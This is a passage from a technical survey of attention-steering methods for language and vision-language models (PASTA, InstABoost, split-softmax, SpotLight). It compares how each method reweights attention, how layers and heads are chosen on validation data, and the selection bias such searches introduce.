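Because the attention weights are renormalised, multiplying those outside the span by $\alpha$ is the same as multiplying those inside it by $M = 1/\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues chose to shrink the outside weights because they considered it numerically more stable. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and warned against 0, which would remove the rest of the context from the steered heads. PASTA steers only heads that did well in a profiling run.

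InstABoost, Guardieiro and colleagues' method, adds a constant $B$ to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head of every layer. This is the plain logit bias described earlier, so the instruction's new attention mass is $\pi' = M\pi/(M\pi + 1-\pi)$ with $M = e^B$.

They derive this rule from an idealised transformer in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt supply competing rules, and attention spreads evenly over the rules that apply. Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply at one step. To erase a fact that the model has already established, or to force in a false one, the competing side then needs more influence than before by a factor of

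$$\frac{mM + k}{m+k}$$

If $\pi$ is the instruction's share of the applicable rules, $m/(m+k)$, this factor is $M\pi + 1 - \pi$, the sum that renormalisation divides by. It can be much smaller than $M$. For example, it is 1.4 when $\pi = 0.10$ and $M = 5$. Dividing by this sum also weakens harmless context that the answer needs, so the theory predicts over-focus when $B$ is too large.

Inside a single head, PASTA and InstABoost apply the same rule but use different names for its strength. They differ in which heads they change and how large $M$ is.

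### Rules that react to current attention: split-softmax and SpotLight

PASTA and InstABoost use the same multiplier regardless of how much attention the span already has. The other two rules first measure the span's current attention, separately in each head and at each position.

Split-softmax, from Li and colleagues, raises the mass to a power $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi' = \pi^k$$

To change the span's attention mass from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, the method multiplies the weights inside the span by $\pi^k/\pi$ and those outside by $(1-\pi^k)/(1-\pi)$, so the weights still sum to 1. A $k$ of 1 changes nothing, and smaller values boost the span more. Li and colleagues wanted to counteract the loss of attention over a long conversation, and they chose a power because it worked well in practice, rather than deriving it. A power suits this purpose because the boost grows as the mass shrinks. For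 $k = 0.5$, the equivalent multiplier is $1 + 1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 4.2 at a mass of 0.10 and 11 at a mass of 0.01.

SpotLight starts from a target mass $\tau$. If the span already has at least that much, nothing changes. Otherwise every token in the span gets the bias

$$B = \log\frac{\tau}{\pi}$$

which multiplies its unnormalised weight by $\tau/\pi$. The aim of Venkateswaran and Contractor was a correction in proportion to the shortfall, one that fades to zero as the mass approaches the target.

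The result still falls short of the target. Multiplying by $\tau/\pi$ brings the span's weights to a sum of $\tau$, but the other weights still sum to $1-\pi$. Renormalisation then divides everything by $1+\tau-\pi$, which is more than 1:

$$\pi' = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau-\pi}$$

For a mass of 0.10 and a target of 0.30, the new mass is $0.30/1.20 = 0.25$. Reaching 0.30 exactly would take a multiplier of 3.86 instead of 3. A proof in the SpotLight paper shows that a boosted span's new mass lies between $\tau/(1+\tau)$ and $\tau$, so it is at most the target. Guardieiro and colleagues, however, describe SpotLight as guaranteeing at least the target mass.

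### The four rules on one span

The table applies each rule to a span with a mass of 0.10, and then to spans with much less and much more.

| Rule and setting | Multiplier at 0.10 | New mass from 0.10 | From 0.01 | From 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| SpotLight, target 0.30 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
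| InstABoost, M = 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| InstABoost, M = 19 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.95 |

The usual settings of these methods differ widely. PASTA's $\alpha = 0.01$ means $M = 100$, while Guardieiro and colleagues tuned InstABoost over a range from 1 to 20. The SpotLight experiments used a target of 0.1, at which a span with a mass of 0.10 gets no boost. PASTA can use a large multiplier partly because it leaves most heads unchanged. When Venkateswaran and Contractor compared the two methods, they ran PASTA at $\alpha = 0.01$ in 75 heads and SpotLight at a target of 0.1 in every head. Their comparison can't show which formula is better, because the strength and the choice of heads differed too.

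The rules differ most in heads that put almost no attention on the span. When a head gives the span 0.01 of its attention, InstABoost with $M = 5$ barely changes the head, while SpotLight multiplies the span's weights by 30. A constant bias therefore preserves much of the specialisation among heads, which SpotLight overrides by raising every head's attention to the instruction to a similar minimum.

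Venkateswaran and Contractor argue that a fixed bias over-steers heads that already attend enough, as in the last column, where $M = 5$ raises a span's attention from 0.50 to 0.83. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that SpotLight's bias can take too much attention from the user's question, and report answers that drift from it at high targets. The arithmetic for one head doesn't obviously support this second objection. With a target of 0.30, SpotLight leaves at least 0.70 of the attention for other text in any head it boosts, whereas $M = 19$ leaves 0.32 in a head where the span began at 0.10. The harm may come from the heads that would otherwise have ignored the instruction, since SpotLight changes all of them at once.

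A target also doesn't account for how much the span contains. If ten instructions together receive 12% of a head's attention, a target of 0.1 does not increase their share, even though they average only 1.2% each. A longer list of instructions may therefore need a higher target.

Reactive rules are especially sensitive to whether the span includes the attention sink, because the sink changes the mass they measure. The earlier head puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token, 0.05 on the instruction and 0.15 on the rest. If the span is the instruction alone, split-softmax with $k = 0.5$ raises the instruction's share to 0.22. If the span also includes the first token, the measured mass is 0.85, and the instruction's share rises only to 0.054. SpotLight with a target of 0.1 would nearly double the instruction's share if the span were the instruction alone, but would do nothing if it included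 the first token. As printed, the spans in the formulas of Li and colleagues and Guardieiro and colleagues start at the first position, where the sink normally is. The SpotLight spans start later in the prompt.

### Before or after the softmax

Zhang and colleagues considered adding a constant to the span's attention weights instead of multiplying them, but rejected it because addition evens out the differences within the span. Suppose a head gives 0.08 to "French", 0.02 to "in", and the remaining 0.90 to text outside the span. Multiplying the first two weights by 5 and renormalising gives 0.29 and 0.07, which keeps the ratio at four to one. Adding 0.2 to each and renormalising gives the same total, 0.36, but splits it into 0.20 and 0.16. Addition therefore removes most of the head's preference for "French", the word that matters, and a larger constant would make the two weights almost equal.

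This argument applies to weights that have already been through the softmax, so it doesn't count against InstABoost or SpotLight, which add their constant to the scores before the softmax. Adding a constant to the scores multiplies the weights, so the two words end up with 0.29 and 0.07 again. IBM's steering toolkit implements PASTA this way, by adding $\log\alpha$ to the scores. But the toolkit's default setting applies $\alpha$ to the span itself, so a value above 1 strengthens the span. Anyone who copied $\alpha = 0.01$ from the PASTA paper into that default would suppress the instruction a hundredfold.

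One experiment seems to contradict this equivalence. Venkateswaran and Contractor compared SpotLight's bias with scaling the finished attention weights to match the target. Scaling did worse, and its performance dropped sharply as the target rose. They attribute this to abrupt changes in attention caused by modifying the weights directly. But the same multiplier gives the same weights either way, so the two versions must have differed in something else. A likely difference is how strongly they shifted attention. If the span starts with 0.10 of the attention and the target is 0.80, SpotLight's bias raises its share to only 0.47, while scaling to match the target would raise it to 0.80 and leave the rest of the prompt with 0.20 instead of 0.53.

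## Choosing the range of layers on validation data

Anyone who uses one of these rules must also choose which layers to apply it to. Dong and colleagues tested many ranges of layers on validation data and kept the best range for each task.

### The search in GPT-2

They chose among layers rather than heads because the heads within a layer learn very different attention patterns, which can change from one training session to the next. A list of useful heads might therefore be worthless after another round of fine-tuning, and each of their tasks needed its own. So they reweighted whole layers and tuned only where the range starts and ends. The procedure goes like this:

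1. Fix everything else: the fine-tuned model, the reweighting rule, the decoding method and the score that will decide the winner.
2. List the candidate ranges. In the 2021 search, a range could start at layer 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 32, and end at layer 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 36.
3. Drop the pairs whose end does not come after their start. Nine ranges start at layer 0, eight at layer 4, and so on down to one at layer 32, which makes 45.
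4. Generate text for the validation examples with each range, and once with the unmodified model.
5. Keep the range with the best score and run it on the test set.

The layers of GPT-2 Large run from 0 to 35, so an end point of 36 makes sense only if the range stops just before it. On that reading, the winners were:

| Task | Winning range | Layers reweighted | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
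| Stories | 8–32 | 24 | 5,269 |
| Explanations | 12–32 | 20 | 1,532 |
| Concept sentences | 24–32 | 8 | 4,018 |

The last figure in the table is probably the number of reference sentences rather than separate prompts. The CommonGen test set has 7,644 entries when counted the same way, but its 5,988 concepts make only about 1,500 prompts, with about four concepts in each.

All three winning ranges skip the first eight layers and end at layer 32. If the ranges had been chosen at random from the 45 candidates, all three tasks would share an end point only once in 45 times. Perhaps reweighting the last four layers does some harm, though it is easy to find a pattern in three results after the fact. It is a little surprising that the story range skips the first eight layers, because attention to the latest sentence was most lopsided in the early and middle layers, so a balancing rule should have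 had plenty to correct there.

The validation scores of the rejected ranges would help to settle such questions, but Dong and colleagues report only the ranges they selected, without scores. Readers therefore can't tell whether 24–32 beat 20–32 by a large margin or a tiny one. The paper also doesn't specify which measure of "performance" was used to choose the ranges. For stories, it could have been repetition, relevance or the number of distinct tokens.

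### Why the winner looks better than it is

Any score on a limited set of examples is partly luck. Take a yes-or-no score, such as whether a judge accepts an explanation, and suppose that the true acceptance rate is 50%. On 1,532 examples, the measured rate typically misses the true one by about one standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1532}} \approx 0.0128$$

The standard deviation of each score is about 1.3 percentage points. Suppose reweighting has no effect and the 45 ranges get independent scores, some above 50% and some below. The search keeps the highest. The largest of 45 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected range will appear to gain about 2.2 × 1.28 = 2.8 points by chance.

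The inflation grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples:

| Validation examples | One standard error | Apparent gain, best of 5 | Apparent gain, best of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 1,532 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 5,269 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Layers are often chosen on small validation sets. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) added vectors to make 14 models write analogies, and tried every layer of each model on 100 development prompts. The table doesn't apply directly because the paper's score combines three ratings, but 100 prompts is not many for ranking dozens of layers.

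In practice the inflation is smaller than the table suggests, partly because the ranges overlap. Ranges 8–32 and 12–32 share 20 layers, so they will often produce the same text and get nearly the same score. The 45 scores behave like a smaller number of independent scores.

Every range also runs on the same examples, so an unusually hard batch lowers all the scores and has little effect on the differences between them. The remaining chance variation comes from the examples on which reweighting changed the verdict. If each range flips a random tenth of the verdicts, the relevant standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/1532}$, or 0.77 points, and the best of the 45 ranges would appear to gain about 1.7 points by chance instead of 2.8.

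Pairing steered and unsteered runs takes more care when the output depends on random draws. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) added a bias to attention scores in a model that plans a car's path. The planner starts from random noise, and in three test cases, paths planned without the bias differed by 3.23 metres on average between random seeds. The bias moved the path by only about 11 centimetres. They could measure this small effect because they used the same seed for the steered and unsteered runs, and repeated runs with the same seed were identical to the last bit.

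### What a separate test set repairs

Any luck that helped a range of layers score best on the validation set doesn't carry over to a separate test set, so on average the search doesn't inflate test scores. The GPT-2 results described earlier come from test sets. For the concept sentences, one standard error on 5,988 concepts is roughly half a point, so a gain of 2.7 points is unlikely to come from the search or the sample of concepts.

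The test set can't improve the choice of range. If noise in the validation scores put a mediocre range on top, the test score is still an unbiased estimate of that range's performance. The test score also doesn't show that the chosen range beats its neighbours, because only the chosen range is tested. The estimate is no longer unbiased if someone looks at the test results and then picks another range.

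Sometimes researchers choose the layer before making any such split. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how models resist a disruptive vector added to their hidden states. It tested Gemma-2-27B at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, where resistance appeared more often. For Llama-3.3-70B it used layer 33 because the behaviour was clearer there, and it acknowledges that choosing a layer after seeing favourable outcomes could bias the results. It made that choice before its main ablation experiments, which reduces that risk, but a layer picked because it shows a lot of resistance is still a poor guide to how much resistance is typical.

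*SAGE* (Song and Yoo, 2026) shows unusually clearly what happens when a layer is chosen and scored on the same questions. Song and Yoo worked with models that answer questions about images by turning each image into visual tokens and processing them alongside the text. They added 5 to the attention scores of the tokens in a probably relevant region and subtracted 2 from those of the other visual tokens, one layer at a time. For their main results, they reported the score from whichever layer did best on each benchmark. They describe these figures as an upper bound.

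They then ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model, with layer 24 on every benchmark. They had picked that layer from attention statistics, without using any answers.

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Best layer for that benchmark | Layer 24 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photos) | 44.0 | 55.4 | 54.6 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 57.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| POPE, F1 score (is an object present?) | 69.3 | 73.0 | 69.9 |
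| MMVP, pairs (telling similar images apart) | 35.6 | 37.8 | 35.7 |

With layer 24, more than 90% of the best-layer gain remained on TextVQA and GQA, but almost none remained on POPE and MMVP. The best-layer gains on POPE and MMVP may have been mostly luck, or layer 24 may be the wrong layer for those benchmarks. Choosing the layer on half of each benchmark and scoring it on the other half would distinguish between these explanations.

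In at least some cases, the best layer may have scored highest by chance. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the best layer was 17 for TextVQA, 3 for POPE, 20 for GQA and 26 for MMVP pairs. When Song and Yoo changed only the tool that marked the region, the best layer for TextVQA moved from 17 to 29 or 30, but the score changed by at most half a point. If many layers work about equally well, small chance differences determine which one scores highest.

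### Layer comparisons in models that process images

Most recent experiments that compare layers for attention reweighting use models that process both images and text, and they usually reweight attention to image patches rather than to an instruction. The results are relevant because these models contain a language model, but a layer that matters for extracting information from an image may not matter for following an instruction in a prompt.

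Nagendra Prasad and colleagues used Alpamayo-R1, a driving model with 36 transformer layers. They located the vehicle ahead in the camera image and added a bias of 4 to the scores of its tokens, which multiplies their unnormalised weights by about 55. They then measured how far the planned path moved, on average over its length, when they applied the bias in different layers:

| Layers with the bias | Mean change in the path (cm) |
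|---|---|
| First 8 | 2.0 |
| Middle 8 | 9.7 |
| Last 8 | 16.7 |
| Last 4 | 11.5 |
| Last 16 | 42.0 |
| All 36 | 67.6 |

The results for the three sets of eight layers support the paper's conclusion that late layers matter more than early ones. But steering the last 16 layers instead of the last 8 added 25.3 cm, more than steering the last 8 alone produced. So the strongest response depends on steering many layers together, including some well before the end.

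All these figures are averages over five video clips. Nagendra Prasad and colleagues also warn that they had no matched control, such as applying the same bias to an equal number of background tokens. The path might respond to any strong disturbance of attention to that part of the image.

Their audit of the software found that the bias never reached the stage where the model writes out its reasoning, before it plans the path. Their code inserted the bias by editing an attention mask, a table of numbers added to the attention scores, and the writing stage ran without a mask. The text was therefore the same in every comparison, which is not evidence that it was robust to the bias. A layer search scored on this text would have given identical results for every range, and someone could have mistakenly concluded that the choice of layers is unimportant.

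Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, are a different group from the one behind split-softmax. They raised attention to image tokens to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the picture. Their rule favours patches to which several heads respond strongly, and it also brings back some of the attention pattern from earlier words. They tested it on 500 images. The table gives the percentage of descriptions with at least one invented object, so lower is better:

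| Layers reweighted | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Shikra | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 28.2 |
| 0–5 | 53.2 | 58.6 | 37.5 | 26.3 |
| 18–32 | 36.7 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 23.6 |
| 0–32 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 21.8 |
| 5–18 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| 5–32 | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 |

The order is the same in all four models. Li and colleagues write that intervening in layers 0–5 "clearly degrades performance", but their figures show a slight improvement over the unmodified model each time. Intervening in these layers does harm only in combination with later layers. In LLaVA, adding layers 0–5 to an intervention in layers 5–32 raises the rate from 16.8% to 28.9%.

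They compared the ranges on the same measure as their headline results, and the headline figure for each of these models is the winning range's score. Picking the best of five equally good ranges would gain only about two points by luck on 500 descriptions, and the gap between 5–32 and 0–32 in LLaVA is 12 points, so luck can't explain much of it. The measure itself is a more serious worry, because it counts objects that the model invented and ignores those it failed to mention, so a shorter or vaguer description can score better.

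### Does any rule about depth survive?

Skipping the earliest layers has the most support. The best GPT-2 settings leave them out, steering them had little effect on the driving model, and in the hallucination study, adding them to a range that worked well spoiled its results. Song and Yoo found much worse damage when they steered two or three layers at once. On TextVQA, steering pairs of layers at the very beginning of LLaVA-1.5 reduced average accuracy to 19.2%, and steering sets of three there reduced it to 2.4%. Sets from the middle and the end of the model all averaged about 62%. Their bias was strong, favouring tokens in the marked region over other visual tokens by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100, so a weaker bias might do less harm in early layers.

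The exceptions come from other kinds of intervention. *ONLY* (2025), which uses selected attention heads in a single layer to reduce invented objects, got its best results with the first layer, though the choice of layer made little difference. *Line of Sight* (2025) added vectors to the hidden states of image tokens and found that the effect shrank with depth. The later layers presumably no longer used those tokens, since erasing them was catastrophic in early layers but mattered much less from about halfway through the model. Similarly, extra attention to a span of text such as an instruction can't add much after the model has finished copying what it needs from it.

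The results don't fit any single rule for choosing between middle and late layers. Intervening on late layers changed the driving model's path more than intervening on middle layers, but in the hallucination study layers 5–18 worked better than layers 18–32 in every model, though the two ranges are nearly the same size. *DimSteer* (2026) added vectors to a text model to change its writing style and tried six layers between 12 and 25. No layer was best in every case, but layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent results, so it chose layer 21. The test used only four prompts, and *DimSteer* does not claim that this choice works for other models.

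The best layers to steer can differ between models with the same architecture. In the diffusion language model from *Steering Without Breaking*, layers 5 to 7 gave the strongest control of sentiment. The paper also tested a model of the same design trained on a different objective. There, steering layers 8 to 10 shifted sentiment by 90.8 percentage points, while steering layers 5 to 7 shifted it by only 38.8. If the training objective alone can change which layers work best, a layer number from another paper is only a starting point.

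The confusion arises partly because the driving study measured the size of the effect, while the hallucination study measured something closer to benefit. The path moved most, by 67.6 cm, when the bias acted in all 36 layers, but Nagendra Prasad and colleagues do not claim that this shift improved the path. In the clips where they could judge the direction, the car tended to move toward the vehicle ahead. If the car should keep its distance, the layers with the largest effect would be the worst choice.

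Reweighting more layers did not always help more. In the hallucination study, reweighting all layers was worse than reweighting layers 5–32, and in *SAGE*, sets of three layers did no better than sets of two. When Song and Yoo steered a random region of the same size in layer 24 with the same bias, every benchmark score was at or below that of the unmodified model. This is evidence that the content of the region mattered, and the driving study has no such evidence.

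The choice of range also sets the total strength of the intervention. With the same bias in each layer, a range of 24 layers applies it three times as often as a range of 8. When the longer range wins, its layers may be better, or the model may simply have needed a stronger push. The three sets of eight in the driving study avoid this problem. *TopoSteer* (2026) also avoids it by comparing methods of selecting layers for activation steering with the same vectors, strength per layer and number of layers. In the GPT-2 search, length and position varied together, so the win for 24–32 might reflect how much reweighting the task could tolerate as much as where the reweighting should happen.

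### Cheaper searches and internal signals

A grid search over 45 ranges, with 1,532 explanations for each, requires the model to write 68,940 explanations, which takes about 19 hours at one second each. Allowing every possible start and end in a 36-layer model would raise the number of ranges to 666. Testing a few broad ranges is much faster. *LayerCake* (2025) divided a 32-layer text model into layers 0–4, 5–16, 17–27 and 28–31 and compared these with all layers together. This takes only five runs and makes it less likely that a range scores best by chance, but it can miss a good range that crosses a boundary between groups.

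A single-layer sweep changes one layer at a time, so a 36-layer model needs 36 runs. That is only slightly fewer than the coarse grid needs, but it gives a score for every layer. To choose a range, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) added up the single-layer effects and took the best window of five neighbouring layers, because the effect of its steering vectors was spread over several layers. This needs no extra runs, but it assumes that effects add up, which they did not in the hallucination study. There, layers 0–5 helped slightly by themselves but did harm together with the others, so a sum would have included them.

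*Where to Steer* (2026) extends the sweep by choosing a layer separately for each input. It tries every layer on each training prompt to find the best one, then trains a small predictor to predict the best layer for new prompts. Choosing per input makes the result more sensitive to chance, since each training label is based on a single prompt.

One can also choose layers by examining the model's hidden states or attention weights, without trying the intervention. A common criterion is how well a simple classifier detects the behaviour from a layer's hidden states. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) adds its vector only in layers where that vector, used as a classifier, reaches an F1 score of 0.7. It computes the score on the same data that produced the vector, so the score is likely to be higher than it would be on new data.

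Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, argue that simple classifiers miss features that are tangled together, and they built a more elaborate one. It works the same way for a head or a whole layer:

1. Record the activations for responses that show the desired behaviour and for responses that violate it.
2. Train a small network to compress each activation into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list and to reconstruct the original from them. An extra training term pushes the two kinds of response apart.
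3. Fit one sequence model to the codes from the good responses and another to the codes from the bad ones.
4. For each validation response, compare how probable its codes are under the two models.
5. Score the head or layer by how often a good response ranks above a bad one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

Zhan and colleagues' training took about 50 seconds per head or 3 minutes per layer. Training 36 layers one after another would take about 108 minutes, but training them in parallel is much faster, and they trained 20 layers at a time. The method needs labeled responses, with between 232 and 3,277 training examples per dataset in their experiments, but it doesn't require generating new text for each candidate layer.

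In one test, they tried to make Llama-3-8B answer from either a supplied passage or its own memory when the two contradicted each other. The classifier scored above 0.98 on each of layers 11 to 16 and at chance on layers 0 to 2. Its scores on the other layers varied widely, with 0.89 on layer 6, 0.56 on layer 7, and 0.15 on layer 20, where it reliably got the answer backwards. They steered layers 5 and 11–16. Accuracy was 0.6 to 2.5 points higher than with an earlier method that used the same kind of vector in layers 13–16. The improvement might come from choosing better layers or from steering seven layers instead of four.

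Another experiment compared the five highest-scoring layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the five lowest-scoring ones, on about 50 test questions for each of four traits. For a "survival instinct", the average probability of the matching answer rose from 0.534 to 0.618 with the top five and fell to 0.490 with the bottom five. The top five also did better on the other three traits, by smaller margins. The scores clearly carry some information, but comparing the top five with five random layers would have been a harder test than comparing them with the worst five.

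It is less clear whether such scores suit attention reweighting. REAL measures how well one can read a behaviour from a layer, and Zhan and colleagues then added vectors there. A layer may hold clear information about a behaviour because earlier layers already moved it into place, and changing the attention at that layer would then be too late. Even for added vectors, the most readable layer isn't always the best one to steer. In *Steering Without Breaking*, a classifier read sentiment best at layer 8, just after the layers that gave the strongest control. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) did find that the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, was best both for a classifier and in training runs, but it tried only four layers.

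Song and Yoo chose layer 24 using statistics that are more relevant here because they describe attention itself. For each layer, they measured how much the most-attended image patches stayed the same when the question changed, and how much of the variation in attention scores followed a single pattern. Layer 24 had the lowest value on both, so its attention depended least on a fixed pattern. These measurements require some runs of the unmodified model but no labels. They tested the choice on one model and leave open whether the same relative depth would work in others.

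| Method, for a 36-layer model | Steered runs over the validation set | What else it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in steps of four | 45 | Nothing | Many chances for a lucky winner |
| Single-layer sweep | 36 | Nothing | Misses how layers combine |
| Five broad ranges | 5 | Nothing | Coarse boundaries |
| REAL, by layer | 0 | Labelled responses, about 108 minutes of training | Scores readability, not the effect of steering |
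| Attention statistics, as in *SAGE* | 0 | Several questions per image | Evidence from one model |

These methods work well together. Internal signals or a few broad ranges can narrow the choice to a handful of candidates, and a small search on validation data can then select one. If several neighbouring ranges score similarly well, the middle one is a safer choice than an isolated peak, because chance is less likely to raise all their scores than just one.

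The alternative is to reweight every layer, as Guardieiro and colleagues do with InstABoost. This removes the search and its selection bias, leaving only the strength to tune. It is an open question whether this makes text models perform much worse. In the hallucination study, reweighting every layer did 5 to 12 percentage points worse than leaving out the first few layers, across all four models.

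## Steering selected heads or all of them

Steering a range of layers treats all the heads in a layer alike. PASTA steers only selected heads, because heads in the same layer can do very different jobs, while InstABoost applies its bias in every head. The experiments supporting these two choices seem to contradict each other. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that steering every head of a model gave worse results than not steering it, but Guardieiro and colleagues later steered every head of another model and reported gains.

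### How PASTA finds its heads

Head profiling steers one head at a time and keeps the heads that help on several tasks:

1. Collect several tasks whose prompts contain a marked span, and draw about 1,000 training examples from each.
2. Pick one head. Apply PASTA's rule in that head only, then score the model on the first task's examples.
3. Do the same for every other head, and rank the heads by score.
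4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other tasks, which gives one ranking per task.
5. Keep the heads that appear in the top $k$ of every ranking.

A user needs to search for heads only once per model, but the search takes a lot of computing. LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. Testing each head on four tasks takes 4,096 evaluations and about 4.1 million prompts, which would take 47 days at one second per prompt. Running many prompts at once shortens this a great deal. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports about two hours for PASTA's original search and one or two minutes for a faster way of picking heads. Running 4.1 million prompts in two hours would require 570 a second, so the original search probably used far fewer examples.

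Profiling may need fewer examples. When Zhang and colleagues profiled LLaMA-7B on 200 examples of one task instead of 1,000, its accuracy on that task's main measure fell only from 95.6% to 95.0%. Searching by layer first also reduces the number of evaluations. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced AutoPASTA, in which the model picks the sentences to emphasise. They steered each of 32 whole layers, kept the best six, and profiled only the 192 heads in those layers. This took 224 evaluations instead of 1,024, and the resulting heads produced slightly more exact matches on a question-answering task (15.4% against 14.8%). This method could still miss a good head in a layer where steering the other heads does harm.

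Ranking a thousand heads can favor some that scored well by chance, just as searching over layer ranges can. A score of 60% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the order of heads with similar scores is partly chance. Step 5 is a sensible protection because a head would have to score well by chance on every task to pass it by luck alone.

The number of heads left after step 5 also shows how similar the tasks' head rankings are. If four rankings of $N$ heads were independent, a head would make the top $k$ in all of them with probability $(k/N)^4$. The table compares the number of heads this would leave with the numbers that Zhang and colleagues report, assuming theirs come from all four of their tasks. Their second model was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 with 448 heads.

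| Model | k | Heads kept | Expected from unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 300 | 25 | 8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 400 | 53 | 24 |
| LLaMA-7B | 500 | 86 | 58 |
| GPT-J | 250 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-J | 275 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-J | 300 | 111 | 90 |
| GPT-J | 350 | 153 | 167 |

The head rankings for different tasks are somewhat similar in LLaMA-7B, mostly among the very best heads, but hardly similar at all in GPT-J. Keeping the top 350 heads for each task in GPT-J excludes only the worst 98, so profiling removes bad heads but doesn't find a small group that works well on every task.

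### The 2023 experiments

LLaMA-7B and GPT-J are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no extra training in following instructions. Both are now long out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested them on four tasks, with 5,000 test examples each:

- **JSON formatting.** The model reads a short biography and must give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The steered span is the instruction at the end. One score counts valid JSON, and another counts valid JSON with the right occupation.
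- **Changing pronouns.** The model must replace "she" and "he" with "they" in a biography. The span is again the instruction.
- **Occupations.** The model picks the person's occupation from 28 options. The span is the biography's first sentence.
- **Changed facts.** The prompt gives an old fact and a new one that replaces it, and the model should find the new one more probable. The span is the new fact.

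The baselines for PASTA were a plain prompt (zero-shot), a prompt with three worked examples (few-shot), and prompts that put asterisks or quotation marks around the span. PASTA itself had two versions, one using heads profiled on the three tasks other than the target and one using heads profiled on all four. The averages below give each task equal weight.

| Method | LLaMA-7B, average | JSON valid / correct | GPT-J, average | JSON valid / correct |
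|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.3 | 60.0 / 54.9 | 45.0 | 28.8 / 25.1 |
| Asterisks | 49.4 | 18.6 / 12.7 | 40.6 | 4.4 / 4.1 |
| Quotation marks | 42.2 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 33.9 | 8.8 / 5.6 |
| Few-shot | 73.5 | 84.9 / 73.6 | 59.7 | 84.2 / 72.7 |
| PASTA, other tasks' heads | 85.9 | 88.2 / 49.1 | 77.8 | 46.7 / 34.7 |
| PASTA, target task included | 95.5 | 96.6 / 85.1 | 85.2 | 91.5 / 18.6 |

PASTA raises LLaMA-7B's score from 73.5 with a few-shot prompt to 95.5, a gain of 22 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because PASTA used 1,000 labelled examples of the target task to choose which heads to steer, while the few-shot prompt had three. When the heads are chosen using the other tasks, the gain is still large, at 12.4 points. But three of the four tasks use the same collection of biographies, so this is a mild test of whether the heads suit new tasks.

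Some of the prompts were also weak. On the pronoun task, LLaMA-7B's few-shot accuracy ranged from 43.9% to 84.9% depending on which examples the prompt contained. When Zhang and colleagues reworded that task's instruction for GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy rose from 39.9% to 76.0%, while accuracy with PASTA rose only from 93.0% to 94.8%. So a good part of PASTA's gain here made up for a badly phrased prompt. PASTA is still useful to someone who can't tell which phrasing a model will respond to, but rewording a prompt takes less effort than profiling a model.

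The worst result is GPT-J's JSON output when the target task was included in head selection. The output was valid 91.5% of the time but correct only 18.6% of the time, less often than without steering. The share of valid answers that named the right occupation fell from 87% without steering to 20% with PASTA. LLaMA-7B showed a milder version of this with heads selected on the other tasks, where valid output rose by 28 points and correct output fell by 6. This looks like over-focus on the format instruction at the expense of the biography. Zhang and colleagues write that PASTA with the target task included beats all baselines in all settings, which is true of the first measure for each task but not of JSON correctness.

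For this task they steered 153 of GPT-J's heads, a third of the total, but only 53 of LLaMA-7B's, or 5%. They chose the number using validation data and probably judged each setting by how much output was valid, since judging by correct output should have ruled out a setting this bad. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When most of the instruction came before the biography, steering produced 77.5% valid and 68.1% correct output.

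### Which heads, and how many

Zhang and colleagues then compared steering the profiled heads of LLaMA-7B on the JSON task with steering every head, all 32 heads of one layer, or a single head. Steering the profiled heads worked best. Steering every head did worse than no steering, and they suggest this is because it amplifies the marked text at the expense of other information the answer needs. Results varied widely across single layers and single heads. Their main argument against choosing whole layers is that heads in the same layer could differ a great deal. They don't report results for a random set of heads of the same size, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right heads from the benefit of steering fewer of them.

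Steering more heads made the model follow the instruction more closely, but beyond some point it answered correctly less often and its text became less fluent. The paper recommends steering 50 to 150 heads, which is between 5% and 15% of the heads in LLaMA-7B.

They also tried two other ways of combining the rankings. One steers the top-ranked heads for the task at hand, and the other steers the union of the top-ranked heads across all tasks.

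| Heads steered | LLaMA-7B, average | GPT-J, average | GPT-J, JSON valid / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the task at hand | 96.6 | 93.3 | 85.7 / 79.4 |
| Union | 92.2 | 88.2 | 72.6 / 64.9 |
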